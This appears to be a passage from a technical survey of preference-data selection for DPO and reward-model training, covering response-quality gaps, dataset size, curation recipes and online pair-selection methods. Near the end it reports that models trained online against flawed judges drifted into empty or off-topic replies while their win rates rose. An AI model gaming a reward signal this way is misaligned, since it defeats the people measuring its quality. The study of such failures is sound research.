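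So the difference in quality within a pair can matter more than the quality of the chosen response, mainly when the difference is small. Excellent chosen responses didn't make up for too small a difference, either here or in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Once the difference is large enough, increasing it further adds little, as Pan and colleagues also found, and the quality of the chosen response has more influence, at least on chat evaluations scored by a judge. Pang and colleagues conclude from their tied pairs that absolute quality matters much less than the difference, but they tested only the case where quality is least likely to help.

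Results on reasoning tasks are similar. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems. Pairs from two weak models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, worked about as well as pairs of correct (chosen) and incorrect (rejected) responses from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, although supervised fine-tuning on the 7-billion-parameter model's responses made the tuned model worse. When the rejected responses always came from the 3-billion-parameter model, using stronger models for the chosen responses barely changed mathematics scores but improved science and coding scores. That improvement could come from the higher quality of the chosen responses or from the wider gap between chosen and rejected ones, since both increased together.

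Lee, Zhou and colleagues also built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 problems, covering every combination of correct and incorrect final answers. Mathematics accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Pairing a correct chosen answer with an incorrect rejected one worked best, adding 1.9 points, but even the least effective combination added 0.8. A substantial part of the gain therefore didn't depend on which final answer was correct, and they attribute it to differences in the quality of the reasoning.

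Labels based on model size are sometimes wrong, especially on reasoning tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared such labels with known answers on the roughly one in five pairs where exactly one response was correct. The larger model's response was correct in 84.5% to 89.1% of these pairs on search tasks, but in only about 66% on reasoning tasks.

Errors of this kind are partly random, but a difference in style between two models recurs throughout the dataset. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a feature such as bullet points predicts the label when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, the accuracy of a guess based on it alone is

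$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, picking out the larger model's response by its bullet points is 75% accurate, with ties broken at random, however many pairs there are. DPO can then lower its loss by teaching the model to use bullet points, much as it did with bold headings. When many models write the responses and each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, such habits partly cancel out.

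Curci and colleagues tested the effect of response quality by keeping the prompts of a preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT and generating new responses. The original pairs, which used responses from many models and an external judge, raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Pairs generated by two models lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several choices of those models. Six other models with up to 8 billion parameters also did better when trained on the original pairs.

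This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success on Tülu-3-8B-SFT and on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where data from two small Qwen models gave a score of 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original data. The size of the tuned models alone is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Curci and colleagues also tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. For most of the models they tested, drawing responses from more generators recovered part of the loss, even though generator size still decided the label. The variety of generators is therefore a part of data quality that neither the chosen response's score nor the gap measures.

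## Changing the number of pairs, and curating large datasets

Experiments that fix the number of pairs don't measure how much a model would gain from having more. Suppose a research group has 1,000 prompts with four scored responses each and makes one pair per prompt. It can double the number of pairs by collecting 1,000 new prompts, sampling new responses to the old prompts, or making a second pair from each prompt's existing responses. New prompts add new tasks, and new responses add more examples of good and bad answers to the same tasks. New pairings add no text or judgments, because the responses have already been written and scored.

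### New prompts and repeated prompts

In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested new prompts and new pairings while building the preference data for the Tülu 3 chat models. They followed UltraFeedback's procedure for making pairs. Training on larger sets of pairs with no repeated prompts improved the tuned model on several benchmarks. Their final datasets are therefore large, with 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

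UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Lambert and colleagues combined the same responses into 180,000 and then 383,000 pairs. On average, training on the largest set worked about as well as training on 64,000 pairs, though scores on AlpacaEval, GSM8K and the reading test DROP fell slightly.

Four responses can form six pairs, so 383,000 is practically every pair that the 64,000 prompts allow. The ratings of the four responses already determine all six comparisons. The extra pairs also tend to have worse chosen responses. In the usual version of UltraFeedback, the chosen response is always the best of the four, but among all six pairs it is the best in three, the second-best in two and the third-best in one. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters a lot on AlpacaEval, so the lower quality may have cancelled a small benefit from having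 more pairs.

A larger dataset also lengthens training if the number of passes stays the same, which could by itself explain the improvement with new prompts. The test with repeated prompts makes this explanation less likely, because those sets would have lengthened training too.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, also found that adding repeated prompts with varied responses did not necessarily improve DPO, and that diverse, unique prompts worked better. Repeats are rare in Tülu 3's data, where Geng and colleagues found about 6,000 duplicated prompts while preparing their delta learning experiments.

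The source of new prompts also matters. Lambert and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly higher scores, and a mixture of both worked best. But adding more unused prompts didn't always help. When some from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, were added to the best mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score fell from 62.27 to 61.55. The differences are small (all 14 mixtures in their table score between 60.54 and 62.27), but the final dataset for the smaller model leaves out 82,783 WildChat prompts that the one for the larger model includes.

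### More responses to the same prompts

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sampling more responses to instructions with several constraints, such as a word limit and a required ending. The usual way to make pairs is to choose the response that satisfies more constraints. But the chosen response may break a constraint that the rejected one obeys, and DPO would then teach the model to ignore that constraint. When they sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chosen response did at least as well as the rejected one on every constraint in only 63% of the pairs.

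Reverse preference optimization (RPO) edits the prompt instead of looking for a better response. If the chosen response breaks the rule "fewer than 200 words", RPO changes the rule to "at least 200 words". After such edits, the chosen response satisfies every constraint. Either response can be the chosen one under its own edited prompt, so two responses yield two training pairs.

This gave 20,000 RPO pairs but only 5,000 ordinary DPO pairs from the same sampled responses. To compare the methods at equal sizes, Huang, Lin and colleagues cut down the RPO set and sampled more responses for DPO until they had 20,000 pairs. The table gives scores on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows its constraints throughout five-turn conversations.

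| Method and measure | 5,000 pairs | 15,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, constraints satisfied | 80.56 | 80.91 | 80.25 |
| DPO, instructions satisfied in full | 66.67 | 67.60 | 66.80 |
| RPO, constraints satisfied | 83.47 | 82.07 | 83.10 |
| RPO, instructions satisfied in full | 70.90 | 69.84 | 71.27 |

The model satisfied 71.89% of constraints before tuning, so the first 5,000 DPO pairs raised its score by 8.7 percentage points. Adding another 15,000 pairs did not raise it further. Those pairs came from extra responses to the same prompts, so the result is little evidence of what 15,000 new prompts would have done. The training method, LoRA, may also have limited the benefit of more data, since it adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

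Changing the quality of the pairs had a clearer effect than changing their number. With 5,000 pairs each, RPO satisfied 2.9 points more constraints than DPO, although some of this may come from RPO's loss, which also demands a wider margin when the responses differ on more constraints. Huang, Lin and colleagues also trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs with different gaps between the two responses. The score was 80.9 with a gap of one constraint, 82.9 with a gap of two, and 83.2 with a gap of three or more. Increasing the gap from one to two helped more than using four times as many DPO pairs.

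### Doubling the data with new prompts

New prompts had a large effect in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, who proposed alignment potential. They started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The model being trained wrote the responses, and ArmoRM labelled them. They then compared three ways of doubling the dataset. The first added pairs for another 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, without selection. In the other two, the model rewrote the existing prompts into new ones and answered them, and the researchers kept the best 10,000 pairs, ranked either by explicit margin (the eva method) or by alignment potential. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

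| Model and loss | Before tuning | First 10,000 pairs | Plus 10,000 unselected | Plus 10,000 by explicit margin | Plus 10,000 by alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 23.25 | 29.80 | 42.67 | 39.97 | 42.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 23.25 | 28.45 | 35.75 | 41.12 | 43.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 48.75 | 54.00 | 62.56 | 63.32 | 63.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO | 48.75 | 56.90 | 66.43 | 66.78 | 66.85 |

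Adding 10,000 unselected pairs raised the win rate by 7.3 to 12.9 points. Replacing them with the pairs that had the highest alignment potential raised it by another 8.0 points for Llama with SimPO, but by only 0.2 to 1.3 points in the other three cases. In this size range, the number of pairs usually mattered far more than which pairs were used.

In every row, though, the second 10,000 unselected pairs helped more than the first 10,000. For Llama with DPO, the first batch added 6.6 points and the second added 12.9. If only the pairs' information mattered, the second batch should have added less, because some of it would repeat the first. A likelier explanation is that the shorter run stopped too early. A second pass over the first 10,000 pairs, which the experiment did not include, might have produced much of the same gain.

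Huang and colleagues also compared selected and random data as the dataset grew. They generated new data from 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Gemma on larger and larger selections from the combined pool, ranked by alignment potential. For comparison, they trained on random samples of increasing size from a dataset built on all of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts. Win rates rose with size in both cases, but faster with the selected data. Training on 30,000 selected pairs beat training on the full 60,000 by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 3.4 on Arena-Hard.

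Unlike the BeeS size curve, this comparison includes random samples, but they come from a different set of prompts. The selected data contain rewritten prompts, and the rewriting may have helped even without selection. A random sample of the self-generated pairs would have separated the effect of rewriting from that of selection. The curve for selected data rises even though each larger selection admits pairs with lower scores, so over that range having more pairs helped more than the lower scores hurt.

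### Uncurated and curated pairs for a reward model

With much larger collections, unselected pairs can add almost nothing. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources to train reward models. Using an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, they compared adding pairs uncurated with curating them first. They started from a seed reward model trained on a small filtered dataset. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise its average benchmark score. With curated pairs, the score kept rising, and it rose most in the last stage, which added the most pairs.

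The curation has two stages. In the first, people verify labels under a strict protocol that requires them, for example, to look up factual claims and have code run. Liu and colleagues train a reward model and test it on the verified pairs. For each verified pair, they then retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool, taking more when the model did worse: eight if it ranked the pair wrongly, four if it ranked it correctly with 60% confidence, and one if it ranked it correctly with 95% confidence. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs.

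The second stage runs without people. A pair keeps its label if the best reward model from the first stage agrees with it. If not, language models judge it again. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provides a further check.

Curation kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs, but many of the discarded pairs turned out to be useful once their labels were reversed. Liu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs whose labels looked wrong and added these pairs to the training set, which raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model from 85.8 to 88.6.

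In tests on the first round, better checking of the new pairs led to larger gains. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by only 0.1. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the models' prompts raised it by a further 0.9, while human curation raised the seed model's score by 2.3. In a separate test of the human annotators, the seed model's score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and to 74.2 when they followed the full protocol.

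The filtered sets in the first-round comparison were smaller than the uncurated one, which put curation at a disadvantage. The growth curve for uncurated data is also close to a uniform-sampling control. It stays nearly flat over a wide range of sizes, so a random sample as large as the curated set would probably have done no better. But the seed model's training data had already been filtered once, so the result shows only that uncurated pairs add little to a model that started with filtered data. The result also concerns accuracy on reward-model benchmarks, which He and colleagues found imperfectly predicts how well a reward model's labels train a chat model.

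### The annotations and recipe behind UltraMix

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, curated public datasets for DPO. They first took two models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3's demonstrations and trained each on five datasets separately, with identical settings. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction-following and code, none of which uses a judge to compare open-ended chat.

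| Training data | Size | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference tuning) | | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO (Tülu 3's preference data) | 272,898 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

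The largest dataset did best and the smallest did poorly, but size doesn't explain the whole ranking. ORPO, a mixture of high-scoring pairs from several sources, beat the larger UltraFeedback on both models.

Djuhera and colleagues then annotated every pair. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt with one of 12 task categories, a difficulty level from very easy to very hard, and a quality level from very poor to excellent. A reward model called FsfairX scored both responses. In four of the five datasets, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected program is often a copy of the chosen one with planted bugs.

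The other 20 to 30% include labelling errors, near-ties and mistakes by the reward model. Unfamiliarity with the data is not the explanation, at least for UltraFeedback, because FsfairX's training data included that dataset.

UltraMix combines pairs from all five datasets that met three conditions: the prompt was good or excellent, it was harder than very easy, and the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. The quarter of pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses was then dropped from each dataset, but for Code-Preference-Pairs only the top fifth was kept, so that code would not dominate. When a prompt appeared more than once, only the version with the highest-scoring chosen response was kept. This left 170,000 pairs. Two further steps, intended to restore neglected tasks, brought the total to 187,000 and then to 190,000, 30% fewer than in TuluDPO.

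| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

### Why returning pairs helped

On Llama, the 170,000-pair version had a small lead overall, but its results varied widely between benchmarks. Compared with TuluDPO, it gained 4.7 points on TruthfulQA and 4.2 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but lost an average of half a point on the other 12 benchmarks. Instruction-following, programming and competition mathematics all got worse.

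Djuhera and colleagues attribute the losses to task coverage. Prompt quality and reward measure how good a pair is, but not which skill it teaches, so a filter based on them can unintentionally remove many examples from a category. In their mixture, the share of prompts that seek information or require reasoning had fallen well below TuluDPO's. They also think performance in mathematics and code depends more on the absolute number of examples than on their share of the dataset.

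They therefore added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs whose preference order the reward model confirmed, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high rewards but only average prompts. On Llama, the instruction-following score (IFEval) rose from 79.4 with 170,000 pairs to 81.1 with 190,000, competition mathematics (MATH) from 21.2 to 23.6, and programming (HumanEval) from 65.6 to 69.1. All three scores now exceed TuluDPO's. Leaving out a skill apparently hurts the model more than including slightly vague prompts. The drop in mathematics that Gao and colleagues saw after discarding hard pairs is consistent with this.

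The final version has 20,000 more pairs than the first, but it also dropped many of the first version's pairs. The published shares of each source imply that TuluDPO pairs rose from about 115,600 to 154,100, while UltraFeedback pairs fell from 25,500 to 8,400 and ORPO pairs from 15,300 to 10,400. At least 22,000 pairs therefore left the mixture, and at least 42,000 came in. Even the last step, described as adding 3,000 pairs, must have replaced about 9,000 others. The removal of repeated prompts may be the cause, because many prompts occur in both UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, and a new TuluDPO pair can displace the UltraFeedback pair with the same prompt.

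The improvement could thus come from better task coverage, more pairs, or a larger share of the best single dataset. The task breakdowns don't show which, because they conflict. In one, information-seeking prompts make up 48.6% of TuluDPO, and in another, 38.3%. Adding 20,000 random pairs from the same sources would have directly tested whether coverage caused the improvement.

### Filtering by preference order

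Djuhera and colleagues also tested the filters separately. The order filter keeps only pairs whose chosen response scores higher under the reward model.

| Data and filters | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, order filter | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Mixture, order filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
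| Mixture, prompt quality and task coverage | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Mixture, all filters (UltraMix) | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The order filter seems to help in the second row and hurt in the third, but the two rows use different data. The 54.94 is the score after removing contradicted pairs from TuluDPO alone, while the 51.74 is the score of a mixture that apparently draws on all five datasets. Dilution by weaker datasets doesn't easily explain the lower score. Llama scored 13.8 on MATH with the filtered mixture, compared with 22.8 with filtered TuluDPO and 12.1 before preference tuning. If the mixture contained all the same TuluDPO pairs, it should have kept more of TuluDPO's gain. Djuhera and colleagues don't give the mixture's size or composition, so the cause is unclear.

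The tests on single datasets are easier to interpret. The filter improved the average score for all five datasets on both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and removed 20 to 30% of the pairs in four of the datasets. Randomly removing that many pairs would be unlikely to improve the score in all ten comparisons, so these results are fairly good evidence of a selection gain even without a uniform sample. They also support the explanation that part of the gain from selecting large signed margins comes from leaving out pairs with negative margins.

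In these results, filtered TuluDPO beat the unfiltered dataset, which contradicts the conclusion Djuhera and colleagues draw from the mixtures, that no single filter beats TuluDPO on its own. Filtered TuluDPO also matched the first, 170,000-pair version of UltraMix on Qwen and outscored it by 0.8 points on Llama, so that version of the recipe had no advantage over one simple check. The final UltraMix scores higher than filtered TuluDPO, by 1.1 points on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen, although filtered TuluDPO should contain about as many pairs, between 191,000 and 218,000.

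Test leakage can't be the main cause of the TruthfulQA gain, because filtering TuluDPO alone raised Llama's score from 56.8 to 61.3, most of the way to UltraMix's 63.3. Some leakage is possible, since UltraMix draws directly on UltraFeedback, which includes prompts from TruthfulQA. Lambert and colleagues removed those prompts from the version they used.

A filter for wide margins did worse than the order filter on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. Keeping only pairs with a reward gap above the 60th percentile lowered the average by 1.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, while the order filter raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the direction of the preference is a better signal than the size of the gap. But the margin filter kept only 40% of the data, and there was no random 40% for comparison, so the drop could come from having fewer pairs. A similar comparison on their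 main datasets doesn't resolve this, because the published scores for the margin filter combined with their quality filter are identical to those of the 170,000-pair UltraMix on every benchmark.

### The missing uniform sample

UltraMix beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tested, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But they didn't train on a uniform sample of 190,000 pairs, so the study can't isolate the gain from selection. Tülu 3 improved with new prompts, which suggests that adding pairs helps, though the gain may be small between 190,000 and 273,000 pairs.

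About 36,000 of UltraMix's pairs come from the other four datasets, so a second uniform sample, with the same share from each source as UltraMix, would also be needed to show whether mixing the sources helps without any filtering. Both controls would have taken little compute. Djuhera and colleagues report that training Llama takes 8 GPU hours on UltraMix and 11 on TuluDPO. That saving of 3 hours does not include the compute used to annotate every pair in five datasets, mostly with a 70-billion-parameter model.

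## Choosing pairs while the model trains

Selecting from a fixed dataset saves only training time, because the responses and labels already exist. In online training, the model writes new responses as it learns and a judge labels them. Pan and colleagues note that querying a judge throughout training can add a lot to the cost, so choosing which pairs to label can reduce labeling as well as training time.

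Each round of online DPO starts with a batch of prompts. The current model writes two or more responses to each one, and a selection rule picks some of the resulting pairs. A person, a reward model or another language model then labels them, and DPO updates the model on the labelled pairs. The updated model writes the responses for the next round. With uniform sampling, the rule picks pairs at random.

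A selection rule applied before labelling can't use signed margins, because the labels that determine the sign don't exist yet. It can detect when the model strongly favours one response, but not whether that preference is correct.

### Active preference learning

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed two scores that need no labels. The first is the entropy of the model's responses to a prompt, estimated from $M$ samples:

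$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

High entropy means the model is unsure how to respond. Longer responses have lower log-probabilities, so prompts that call for them also tend to have high entropy. The second score is the absolute implicit margin between two responses, and the rule keeps the pairs with the largest margins. The combined method selects the prompts with the highest entropy and then, among those, the pairs with the largest margins.

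Muldrew and colleagues prefer large margins because they want to find pairs on which the model is confidently wrong. At a margin of 3, a pair's weight in the DPO gradient is 0.95 if the label contradicts the model and 0.05 if it agrees. A near-tie has a weight of about 0.5 either way, so a wide-margin pair has a larger expected weight only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues also restarted training from the original model after each batch of labels, which reset every weight to 0.5. The gradient argument is therefore unlikely to explain their results. Perhaps responses with very different implicit rewards also differ more in quality, which would make their labels more reliable.

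They tested the rules on two models with about 800 million parameters. One completed IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarized TL;DR posts. GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The table gives average win rates over nine runs.

| Task | Labels | Uniform | Entropy | Margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
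| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| TL;DR | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| TL;DR | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| TL;DR | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The standard errors are about one point or less, so the margin rule's larger leads are unlikely to be due to chance. The rule also saved labels on TL;DR, where 384 selected pairs gave a better result than 512 uniformly sampled ones. With only the first 128 labels, the rule did not clearly differ from uniform sampling, as expected, because it has no margins to rank before the first update.

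### An equal-budget test on newer models

Lee and colleagues tested the combined method on newer models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each first fine-tuned on the chosen responses in its dataset. The prompts came from three sets of 10,000 examples, one each from the harmlessness part of HH, the helpfulness part of HH, and UltraFeedback. They gave active selection and uniform sampling the same labelling budget and ran each method three times for every combination of model, dataset and judge.

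The judges were a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa, a strong Skywork reward model, a reward model trained for safety called Beaver-7B, and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge used for training also scored the tuned model's responses against those of the model before tuning. The table shows how often each method had the higher average win rate.

| Judge | Comparisons | Uniform higher | Active higher |
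|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver-7B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 17 | 10 |

Active selection therefore has no consistent advantage. Under the GPT-5 judges it did worse than uniform sampling by 3.4 to 18.7 points, although Oh and colleagues describe its benefit only as negligible. On UltraFeedback, with GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7% of comparisons after uniform sampling and 49.0% after active selection, which left it no better than before tuning. In the five cases where active selection led by more than three points, the results for uniform sampling had standard deviations of about 20 points or more, so at least one of the three runs had probably failed in each case.

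A cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model also took about 20.2 times as long with active selection as with uniform sampling (180.93 seconds versus 8.95). Most of the extra time went into generating more candidates and computing their entropies and margins. This produced no consistent gain from the same number of labels. Three minutes of computing could still be worthwhile if it saved several human labels, which Lee and colleagues priced at 67 cents each.

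Muldrew and colleagues may have got a better result partly because they used fewer labels. They stopped at 768, while the training settings in the newer study imply roughly 10,000 per run. If active selection mainly speeds up early learning, its advantage could disappear by the end of a longer run. On the film reviews, the margin rule's lead had already shrunk from six points to two as labels accumulated, although on TL;DR it grew from one point to four.

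### When win rate rises and ability falls

Oh and colleagues also measured general ability, as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and here they found an exception to the negative result. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness prompts with the Beaver judge, its accuracy changed by an average of −9.55 points (standard deviation 15.90) under uniform sampling and +0.06 points (standard deviation 0.36) under active selection. The uniform sampling figures would fit two runs that hardly changed and one that lost about 28 points. With DeBERTa as the judge, the average changes were −12.35 points under uniform sampling and −0.39 under active selection.

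Active selection may therefore prevent some collapses in fragile models, but it didn't do so reliably. On harmlessness prompts, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in three cases under uniform sampling and in none under active selection. On UltraFeedback, each method had three such drops. One of those under active selection was Llama trained with the DeBERTa judge, which lost 9.42 points but gained 1.11 under uniform sampling. Collapses were too rare in this experiment to show which method is safer.

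Researchers who look only at the win rate can miss a collapse. Oh and colleagues tracked the responses to 16 prompts in one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge. The responses averaged 206 characters before training and 59 after 200 steps, when ten of the 16 were empty. By step 500 all of them were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%. An empty response can't contain anything harmful, which may be why a safety-trained reward model scored it above real answers.

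The judge's mistakes don't show in the win rate because the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the results. Online training can also amplify a mistake. When the judge prefers a very short reply, DPO makes such replies more likely, so more of them appear among the next round's candidates. A fixed dataset doesn't have this feedback because its responses don't change. The weak DeBERTa judge rewarded a different failure. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with this judge replied with a remark about an election.

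Stronger judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points on average. With Skywork, all three models collapsed on UltraFeedback under at least one selection method. On harmlessness prompts with GPT-5-mini, active selection gave slightly higher accuracy than uniform sampling for all three models, but lower win rates. This may be because the actively selected pairs changed the models less.

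Oh and colleagues list several limits. They tested one active method, on two datasets, with models of at most 7 billion parameters. Rules that look for variety might do better. One such method comes from Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*. It selects the pair whose gradient differs most from those of the pairs already labelled:

$$\max_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2}\ \big\lVert \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2) \big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

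Here $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, and the matrix $V$ records the directions that earlier pairs covered. A pair similar to those already labelled gets a low score. This resembles the active-learning rule for linear rewards that Das and colleagues analysed, but uses the language model's gradients in place of known features. Because long responses tend to have smaller gradients, the method scales all gradients to the same size to avoid favouring short answers. Lin, Verma and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing ones across several models and datasets. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) uses a rule that explores by drawing at random from the reward functions that remain plausible, and also reports learning more than existing methods from the same number of labels.

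### BeeS in repeated rounds

Deng and colleagues extended BeeS to online training by selecting pairs after labelling. In each of three rounds, the model wrote responses to 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst response to each. BeeS then kept 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round | Llama-3-Instruct, all 20,000 | Llama-3-Instruct, BeeS 5,000 | Llama-3-Base, all 20,000 | Llama-3-Base, BeeS 5,000 |
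|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.51 | 42.20 | 17.64 | 16.35 |
| 2 | 42.51 | 46.40 | 23.06 | 23.79 |
| 3 | 44.51 | 48.49 | 29.03 | 32.31 |

After three rounds, BeeS led in length-controlled win rate by 4.0 points on the instruct model and 3.3 on the base model. Its leads in raw win rate were 1.9 and 3.1 points, and the 1.9-point lead is within the margin of error. (The paper's introduction swaps the instruct model's two final scores, giving 54.99 as the length-controlled win rate when it is the raw one.) Selection saved only training time, because the model still had to write responses to all 20,000 prompts and the reward model still had to score them.

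The main results compare BeeS only with training on all 20,000 pairs, not with training on 5,000 uniformly sampled ones. The 4.0-point lead is therefore $S - F$, which doesn't isolate the selection gain. Deng and colleagues conclude that on-policy data are highly redundant, but without results from a uniform sample, they can't tell redundant pairs from harmful ones.

### Choosing prompts before the responses exist

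Another group's experiment has a similar control. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Chi Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared BeeS and uniform sampling with their own method, DOTA. DOTA chooses prompts before the model writes any responses to them, which saves generation and labelling as well as training.

DOTA scores a labelled pair by its preference perplexity:

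$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The PFP score is high when the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. Zhang and colleagues justify it as a way to estimate the size of a pair's gradient with little compute. If the reference model is refreshed often, implicit margins stay near zero and every pair has a gradient weight of about one half. The gradient is then proportional to the slope of PFP with respect to the model's parameters. They infer from this that a larger PFP means a larger gradient, but the value of a function doesn't determine its slope, so the score has to be justified by experiments.

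PFP also depends on response length. Suppose each word lowers the log-probability by 0.5, the chosen response has 300 words and the rejected one has 200. Their log-probabilities are −150 and −100, so PFP is 50 even though both responses are equally predictable per word. Selecting for high PFP can therefore favour pairs with long chosen responses, and some judges give longer responses higher scores.

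To score prompts that have no responses yet, DOTA groups similar ones. The model first writes pairs for a random 3% of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues use these to train an embedding model that places a prompt close to the kind of pair it is likely to produce, then sort all the prompts into clusters. DOTA repeatedly samples prompts from the cluster with the highest value of

$$\text{average PFP} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j + 1}}$$

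where $n_j$ counts the draws from cluster $j$ so far, $n$ counts all draws, and $\alpha$ shrinks as sampling proceeds. The second term is larger for clusters that DOTA has rarely sampled, which keeps it from drawing only on a few difficult topics. This is a standard solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide his plays between the slot machine that has paid best and others that might pay better.

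Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of online DPO on HH prompts, training on 30% of the pairs in each round. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks with definite answers and four sets of open-ended prompts.

| Model and tasks | Uniform 30% | BeeS 30% | DOTA 30% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, definite answers | 39.25 | 41.56 | 42.79 | 42.43 |
| Llama-3-8B, open-ended | 57.21 | 59.97 | 61.88 | 61.95 |
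| Qwen3-4B, definite answers | 49.44 | 51.47 | 52.60 | 52.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | 69.20 | 71.66 | 73.00 | 72.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, definite answers | 42.89 | 44.80 | 45.57 | 45.79 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, open-ended | 69.21 | 71.04 | 72.93 | 73.72 |

BeeS beat uniform sampling by 1.8 to 2.8 points, so it is more likely that part of its lead in Deng and colleagues' experiment was a real selection gain. But here it scored 0.9 to 2.7 points below training on everything. DOTA's selection gain was 2.7 to 4.7 points, enough to roughly match training on the full data. The gains on tasks with definite answers suggest that longer responses don't fully explain them. Each score is an average of three runs. The ranking of uniform sampling, BeeS and DOTA on Llama's open-ended tasks stayed the same when Gemini-3-Pro, Grok-4-Base and GPT-5.1 served as judges.

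DOTA needed only 3 to 7% more compute than uniform sampling, while active preference learning increased the time twentyfold. BeeS needed about twice as much compute as uniform sampling because it generates and scores every pair first. With the compute that BeeS used on Llama, uniform sampling could have trained on about 57% of the prompts instead of 30%, so comparing the two methods at an equal number of training pairs favors BeeS.

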